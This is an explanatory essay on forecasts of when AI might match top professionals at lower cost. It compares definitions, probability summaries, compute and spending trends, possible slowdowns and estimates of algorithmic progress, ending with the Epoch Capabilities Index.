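# When AI could match top professionals while being faster and cheaper: what drives estimates of 2029 to 2035

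## What is being forecast, and how a date is derived

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will be able to do the intellectual work that people are now paid to do, such as writing software, drafting contracts or running a research project. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People define AGI in quite different ways, which accounts for some of the disagreement over dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions, ranging from matching a well-educated adult on adapted psychological tests to causing economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

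A narrower target is AI that does cognitive work as well as top human professionals, but faster and at lower cost. Several published dates for something close to this fall between 2029 and 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave December 2030 and January 2035 as their even-odds dates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), then moved both about a year and a half earlier in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures, 2025) lists other methods, including an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, which gives 2034, and a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, which gives the end of 2031.

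### Three conditions, several definitions

The closest match in the literature is top-expert-level AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term as "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* (2024), with explicit conditions on speed and cost. The AI Futures Project kept the quality condition and turned it into a thought experiment. A system counts as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, were it placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses almost the same threshold for one trajectory.

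FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, compared individual forecasters in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) using a single definition, "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". It acknowledged that this definition fit some of the forecasters only loosely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on forecasting questions), gave its own definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Academic surveys use two older targets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which concerns tasks, and "full automation of labor", which concerns occupations.

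| Target | Which humans | How much of the work | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all tasks that people can do remotely | At least twice as fast | At most 5 times the human cost |
| AI Futures' TED-AI | Top experts | 95% of US remote jobs, after three months' preparation | No condition | Any tenth of those jobs on half of US AI computing power |
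| FutureSearch's definition | "Humans" | Most purely cognitive labour | Better | Better |
| Forecasting Research's AGI | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No condition | At most 5 times the human cost |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | No condition | Cheaper |
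| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation, physical ones included | No condition | Cheaper |

TED-AI sets the strictest standard for quality. A system could pass the panel's test while one professional in ten still did better work. However, a footnote on the Institute's page defines the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would put the panel's standard close to TED-AI's. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was among the least strict, setting the bar at the median person paid to do a task, for more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

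The range of tasks a definition covers may well affect the date more than the quality it requires on each. AI abilities are uneven, so if a definition includes "every" or "virtually all" tasks, its date depends on whatever AI does worst. FutureSearch's definition requires only "most", so AI can meet it while still falling short on a large minority of the work. One commenter under Greenblatt's post argued that by the time a system reaches the TED-AI bar on its weakest task, it will be far beyond people on most of the others. By that reasoning, TED-AI comes well after AI outclasses experts in, say, programming.

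The definitions match the everyday phrase "faster and cheaper" least well on cost. FutureSearch and the academic surveys require AI to be cheaper, while Greenblatt and the forecasting panel allow it to cost up to five times as much as a person. Greenblatt first wrote "2x cheaper" but removed it because prices would react. Once AI beats top experts, he expects wages to fall and computing prices to rise until employers are closer to indifferent between AI and human workers, which would partly erase a cost advantage measured at market prices. As an alternative, he suggested requiring "2x cheaper" at the wages and computing prices that earlier trends would have produced.

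The same commenter objected to the five-times limit, arguing that human labour is hardly obsolete if people remain five times cheaper at some tasks. But an AI's costs also vary across tasks, so if it reaches the limit only on its most expensive task, it is probably cheaper than people on most of the rest. TED-AI is therefore a fair stand-in for the three-condition target in most professions, though a system could qualify and still cost more than people in a few.

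A forecast also depends on which professionals the AI is compared with. Professionals now use AI themselves, and an expert who hands the whole task to an AI does not provide an independent standard. Greenblatt therefore compares AI with experts who can use only the AI available in January 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute compares it with professional performance in 2025.

### Tasks, whole jobs and actual use

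The combined forecast in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. This gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, or very nearly. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey's wording rules that out by telling respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

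The order of the questions may have contributed to the gap between the two dates. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered four specific occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which draws attention to the hard cases. The gap also appeared in the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years, much later than their date for high-level machine intelligence. Quoting 2047 as "what AI researchers think" leaves out the later of their two answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions, whereas earlier summaries led with the task question alone.

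Still, respondents may have sensed a real difference between tasks and jobs. Much of a job is knowledge that nobody has written down. A comment under Greenblatt's post gives the example of engineers deep in the supply chain for AI chips, who know their particular operation in detail. An AI might be unable to do such a job on the first morning but able to take it over after a month of learning from them. Under Greenblatt's original wording, that AI probably would not count as matching the professional, and the commenter worried that this could push the TED-AI date far beyond the point at which AI beats people at everything important. Greenblatt replied that he now means an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to one job. The AI Futures Project allows three months of preparation for the same purpose. Tom Davidson, who built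 an earlier model of AI progress, allowed a year, counting a task as readily automatable if organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments in that time.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity or employment. These dates can be far apart. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electrification may be a poor guide to how long the delay will be for AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Most forecasting methods estimate when the capability will first exist. The Forecasting Research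 Institute's definition is one step closer to use because it covers only commercially available systems.

### What a single year stands for

Forecasters rarely believe in one date. They spread probability over many years, and the year in the headline is a summary of that spread. Take an invented example:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6% | 6% |
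| 2029 | 12% | 18% |
| 2030 | 16% | 34% |
| 2031 | 13% | 47% |
| 2032 | 10% | 57% |
| 2033 | 8% | 65% |
| 2034 | 6% | 71% |
| 2035 | 5% | 76% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2030, although this forecaster thinks the event is about five times as likely to fall outside 2030 as in it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here it is 2032, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because only 34% of the probability falls in or before 2030, while 66% falls after it.

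Forecasts of AI usually have this lopsided shape, partly because the predicted date can't be earlier than the present but has no latest limit. Another reason, which AI Futures gave in reply to a reader, is that computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress remains covers more years. Suppose that a capability must double ten times, give or take four, and that it doubles twice a year for five years and once a year after that. Six doublings take three years, ten take five and fourteen take nine, so needing four fewer doublings brings the date forward by two years, while needing four more delays it by four. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for full automation of coding was far more lopsided, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

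Confusing these summaries leads to false news reports. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, had compared its old most likely year (the mode) with a new figure of a different kind and reported the difference as a change of view. The new figure was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median of the dates it gives when the inputs vary. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but readers could not work out the size of that shift from a mode.

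A conditional forecast gives a date on the assumption that something else holds. If the invented forecaster assumes arrival by 2045, the last 10% drops out, and the median falls where the original forecast reaches 45%, half of the remaining 90%. That is 2031, a year earlier than before, even though the forecaster has no new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 on the condition that they do. Without that condition, the chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057, assuming a straight line between the experts' conditional 50% and 75% dates (2050 and 2065).

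The AI Futures Project attaches a different kind of condition to its dates. Since its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it. Its forecasters admit that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had assumed something different from what their documentation implied. If a deliberate slowdown is likely, the group's newer dates are too early as predictions of what will actually happen.

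### From growing inputs to a date

Forecasters who derive a date from evidence, rather than just asking people for one, usually start from the premise that models become more capable as AI companies buy more computing power and their researchers find better algorithms. They choose a measure of capability, decide what level on it would amount to the target, and extend the measure's trend to find the date when it reaches that level.

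The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons for software tasks. The forecasters extend METR's trend and guess the horizon at which an automated coder would exist. They define this as AI that a leading AI company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to keep its human software engineers instead.

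That guess is uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would need to be a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times a month, or a little over ten doublings, so with steady growth at one doubling every four months, the two are about three and a half years apart. In August 2026 the group added two other measures, AI company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming), largely because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

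An automated coder is also a long way from an AI that matches top lawyers or physicians. To get from one to the other, the model estimates how soon AI could take over the rest of AI research and how fast it would then improve. Its builders call the last step, converting research ability into general ability, "very rough". Judging whether the resulting system would also be faster and cheaper than professionals requires separate evidence.

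The forecaster also cannot simply extend the capability trend in a straight line. Time horizons may grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. AI that speeds up AI research feeds back into the start of the chain and makes the trend steeper. But limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy could slow the growth of the inputs within a few years.

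## Growth in computing power, and what could slow it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts usually use as the unit of AI computing power, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them running at 30% of that speed for two months would do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same 30%, 200,000 H100s would need a little over three months to do that many.

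### How fast it has grown

The main measured rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, and related data pages.

| What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5x (90% interval 4x to 6x) |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x |
| Length of training runs, since 2020 | 1.4x |
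| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4x |

Most of the fivefold growth comes from higher spending. Spending rises 3.5x a year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before, which multiply to 5.2x. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses annual figures of 2.5x for investment and 1.5x for hardware over the past decade as a whole, or about 4x together. On either set of figures, if developers stopped raising their spending, compute would grow by only about 1.5x a year.

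The physical factors explain only 3.5x of the 5x annual growth. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reported from an Epoch study that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6x a year and their total performance 2.5x, so each chip became about 1.6 times faster annually. Training runs also got 1.4 times longer each year, which brings the total to 3.5x. Developers may have used a larger share of each chip's speed or a larger share of their chips for a single run, or the studies may cover different years and machines. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). After that, they would need more chips to keep up the same growth.

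The latest revision concerns the supply of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) repeats that figure. By October, Epoch estimated that newly sold capacity had grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The October estimate is lower partly because it starts later and so leaves out the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

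### Why the trend is harder to read since 2025

AI companies rarely publish their training compute. Outside estimates are scarce for closed models released after early 2025, and there are none for those released in 2026. If training compute grows 5x a year, the largest run of late 2026 should use about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight or nine times as many as Grok 4, but there is no published figure to check this against.

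The best model is also no longer reliably the one with the most training compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve models. One was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever worked. The other was to use more computation during inference, when the finished model runs and can do far more "thinking" before it answers.

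A company's total computing power is therefore a useful second measure. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. But about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing power went to experiments, not to final training runs. A company can therefore keep its training runs growing for a while after growth in its total slows, by moving chips to training from other uses. Rising customer demand makes this harder, because serving customers takes chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's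 capacity to generate tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing 3x to 4x a year while demand grew about 10x.

### What pays for growth, and what limits it

In April 2026, the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year and still could not meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Once it does, they have to borrow or draw on their savings.

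So far lenders seem willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. But Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google guaranteed the rent on the buildings. Investors charged 8.5% interest on another $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't support, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt it did. Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of the five companies whose spending is outrunning their cash, so this kind of guarantee can't keep growing for ever.

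The leading developers have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If growth in the world total slows to 2.5x a year, the current rate for chip sales, they reach 80% in about three years. After that, their growth depends on total chip production. To keep growing 4x a year, they would need the world's AI capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

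The time and cost of building data centres could also slow growth. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. OpenAI has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the increase from the end of 2025 would cost about $380 billion to build. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, so memory makers have a large influence on the price of computing.

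The largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the largest site would pass five million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site with a known plan, should reach 3.7 million by then. The announced projects therefore fall somewhat short of the trend, though other companies may have undisclosed plans, and developers can spread a training run over several sites.

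Bigger computing projects take longer, and investors want to see returns before they commit to the next step, so growth slows as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the wait at about half a year for a company buying tens of thousands of chips, one to two years for an ordinary new data centre, two to three for a power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. The article estimated that one company would have a trillion-dollar stock of computing hardware around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time implied. It assumed that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2x a year. OpenAI has since said it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, so its budget did not yet show the slowdown.

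### Two paths to 2035

To see how much a slowdown would matter, suppose training compute grows 5x a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, and then either continues at that rate or drops to 2x a year. The cost columns are based on three assumptions: a leading run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026 (an invented starting point), its cost rises 3.5x a year while compute grows 5x a year, and chips keep improving by 1.49x a year.

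| Path | Compute, end of 2029 | Compute, end of 2035 | Cost of a run, end of 2029 | Cost of a run, end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year throughout | 125x | about 2 million x | $43 billion | $79 trillion |
| 5x a year, then 2x after 2029 | 125x | 8,000x | $43 billion | about $250 billion |

By the end of 2035 the paths differ by a factor of about 240. The slower path reaches 8,000x about three and a half years later than the faster one. A forecast for 2029 depends on whether the current pace lasts three more years, which is conceivable but would be expensive. Forecasters can't assume it will last until 2035, because a single training run would then cost most of the world's annual output, unless AI had transformed the economy first. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that chip supply could support training runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030.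 Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would lead to runs of about 7 × 10²⁹ operations at the end of 2029, which is within that range.

### From slower compute to a slower time horizon

A 240-fold difference in compute is not a 240-fold difference in ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a small model that converts one into the other, using METR's time horizon as the measure of ability. It has four quantities:

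- *Y*, the time horizon;
- *C*, the compute that goes into training;
- *E*, the compute that goes into experiments;
- *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms, which multiplies *C*.

The time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms only through their product, so Y = F(A × C) for some function F. Algorithms improve through experiments, and improvements may get harder to find as they accumulate. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of research for this:

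growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

where λ and β are positive numbers. Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If E^λ is growing faster than A^β, the fraction rises and algorithms improve faster, until the two are growing at the same pace. At that point the growth rate of A equals λ/β times the growth rate of E. The model's builders reckon that, with compute growing as fast as it has, the adjustment takes only months.

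They then assume that training and experimental compute grow in step. Write γ for the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1%. The result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too. If it remains so, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and halving compute's growth rate would double the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. These are exponential rates, so half of 5x a year is about 2.2x, not 2.5x. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2x a year, as in the example above, the doubling time would rise from seven months to about sixteen.

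If γ is constant, then among models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points. The trend flattened at the highest levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest one. After they corrected for this, a single slope explained 95% of the variation.

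This is decent support, but it comes from only two model families, both well below the 2026 frontier. Most time horizons were also inferred from benchmark scores rather than measured directly. Some flattening remained after the correction, and the delays got longer when the team allowed for it.

These delays come from comparing OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the old trend. A one-month time horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them must happen in the slow years. A one-week horizon at 50% success slips by only two years, or by seven if the flattening is real. If top-expert-level AI requires horizons of months or years at high reliability, a compute slowdown would probably delay it substantially.

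One reason to doubt the proportionality is that AI ability has recently sped up without a matching acceleration in compute. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. New chip capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, with no sign of speeding up. The index and the time horizon are different measures, but if the time horizon behaves similarly, the constant rates the derivation assumes held only for a while.

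The model also treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model applies only until such a process begins. They also tested a version that includes human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. In that version, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

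That result assumes that staff grows only 1.6x a year. If AI did the researchers' work and the effective research workforce grew tenfold a year instead, the same equation would give slightly faster growth in the time horizon than before, even with compute growth cut in half. Whether extra researchers could accomplish that much without extra experiments is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues there is a good chance they could.

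### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a similar expectation for a different reason, which is that each extra unit of compute improves models so little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that halving a language model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times the compute. Developers have already increased compute that much once, and he doubts they can do it many more times. Text is also running short. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations could ideally use 400 trillion tokens. That is more than all of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, although developers can repeat data several times.

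RL kept progress going when this older kind of training faltered, but Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the gains it can deliver with little compute are nearly over. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, plot scores on a mathematics competition against RL training compute and inference compute, both on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The RL line was half as steep, so the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

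Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as the earlier training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL matches the earlier training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by almost ten. Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL, after which developers would have to rely on longer inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", with compute scaling perhaps half as important to progress as it had been. Steady progress during 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast. He acknowledged that developers could find a new method of scaling, and that METR's time horizons might keep rising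 because developers spend more on inference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both halves of the argument. The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year, so a task that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. The 10,000x figure comes from slopes on a few charts from one company. Ord finds the same pattern between o1 and its successor o3, but his comparison with GPT-5 is weak support because OpenAI has not said how much RL it used for that model. In a study of RL at smaller scale, one training method had more than twice the slope of another, so better methods could change the exchange rate considerably.

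*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes more to Ord but still predicts rapid progress. It argues that even if AI's share of the economy stops growing, better algorithms (about 3x a year) and better hardware (1.4x) would together be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every 1.6 years. With training compute growing 5x a year, the same calculation gives a tenfold increase about every ten months, so the reply already allows for progress slowing by nearly half. Even so, it may be too optimistic, because it assumes algorithms keep improving at 3x a year while compute growth slows. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, their estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β implies that algorithms would also improve by only about 1.4x a year, and the tenfold gain would take three and a half years.

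## Better algorithms, and the idea of effective compute

In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, then one of the best models for its training compute. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, compares the two in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). If that pace held for a year, the training compute needed for a given score would fall about fortyfold. Higher running costs offset part of the saving, because the newer model writes much longer answers.

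Forecasters call this yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of capability algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading, since better training data counts towards it too. To add it to the growth of computing power, they use a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year and the base year is 2024. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 then has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶, because a developer using only 2024 methods would need about that many operations to get an equally good model.

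### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The familiar figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. They replaced both quantities with "effective" versions that grow by a fixed percentage every year, then found the percentages that best fit the errors of models released between 2012 and 2023. A later recalculation gave a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x.

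This method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill, who later worked on the compute-slowdown model, argued that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower. But his own estimate with that model was about 3.5x a year, close to the original.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x. They first needed to know how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same, so they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes built to one recipe. They then fitted

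C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the return to compute and b the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

Because k appears in an exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated rate of progress. The estimate is 5x a year using the first Llama generation, 4x using Llama 2 and 20x using Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

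The MIRI Technical Governance Team measured how quickly models came to need less compute to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, the team fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any before them. On the median trend line, the compute needed fell 16x a year. An average weighted by the analyst's judgement gives about 60x. The analyst's overall guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

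Lines like these can be badly wrong, because each is based on a handful of models and the first may have wasted compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month for a year, that fivefold gain would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, but algorithms clearly did not become five times better in that month.

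### Catching up is easier than going first

The 16x to 60x estimate measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier because developers already know the capability is possible and can train on the output of the stronger model that reached it first, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also pointed out that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks.

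A forecast of top-expert-level AI depends on the rate of progress at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to copy. This rate is harder to measure than the rate of catching up to existing models, because it depends on how well a model built with old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time. Catch-up is probably faster, but its rate isn't a strict upper limit on frontier progress. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to reach one level of image recognition performance fell 44x between 2012 and 2019. They warned that this may greatly understate progress, because the measurement starts only when a capability first appears and leaves out the work that made it possible.

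The 3x figure probably understates current progress because it covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the gains from early reasoning models alone were equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's article includes these later gains in a rough guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and cautions that the numbers might have been different on another day.

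### What the rates multiply to by 2029

Genewein and colleagues multiply their growth rates for hardware and investment by 3x for algorithms and round the result down to 10x a year. At that rate, effective compute would be about 1,000 times larger by the end of the decade. The table uses the faster 5x annual growth in training compute measured since 2020 and assumes it continues from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029.

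| Algorithmic gain per year | Where it comes from | Effective compute per year | Total by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Ho and colleagues, low end | 5x | 125x |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 15x | 3,400x |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central | 30x | 27,000x |
| 10x | Epoch AI, author's guess | 50x | 125,000x |
| 16x | MIRI team, median | 80x | 510,000x |
| 50x | Ho and colleagues, high end | 250x | 16 million x |
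| 60x | MIRI team, weighted average | 300x | 27 million x |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 200,000. Even without the catch-up figures and the extremes, rates of 3x and 10x a year give totals that differ by a factor of 37. Whether this changes the estimated date depends on how effective compute translates into ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of that translation, because models soon reach its top score and developers move on to harder tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare two models from different years even if they have no test in common, because other models that took both sets of tests connect them. The method, which Ho and colleagues describe, fits this equation to all the scores at once:

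score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. A model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50%. If α is 1, one more unit of capability brings the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%, so the benchmark gradually stops distinguishing good models from better ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

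The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch refits all the scores as it adds results, so older ones can move by a few points, as Globaia notes beside its chart of the index.

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the equation with k and b, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. If effective compute also grows by a constant factor each year, the index rises in a straight line over time. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so the roughly straight line comes from the data and isn't built into the method.

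| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
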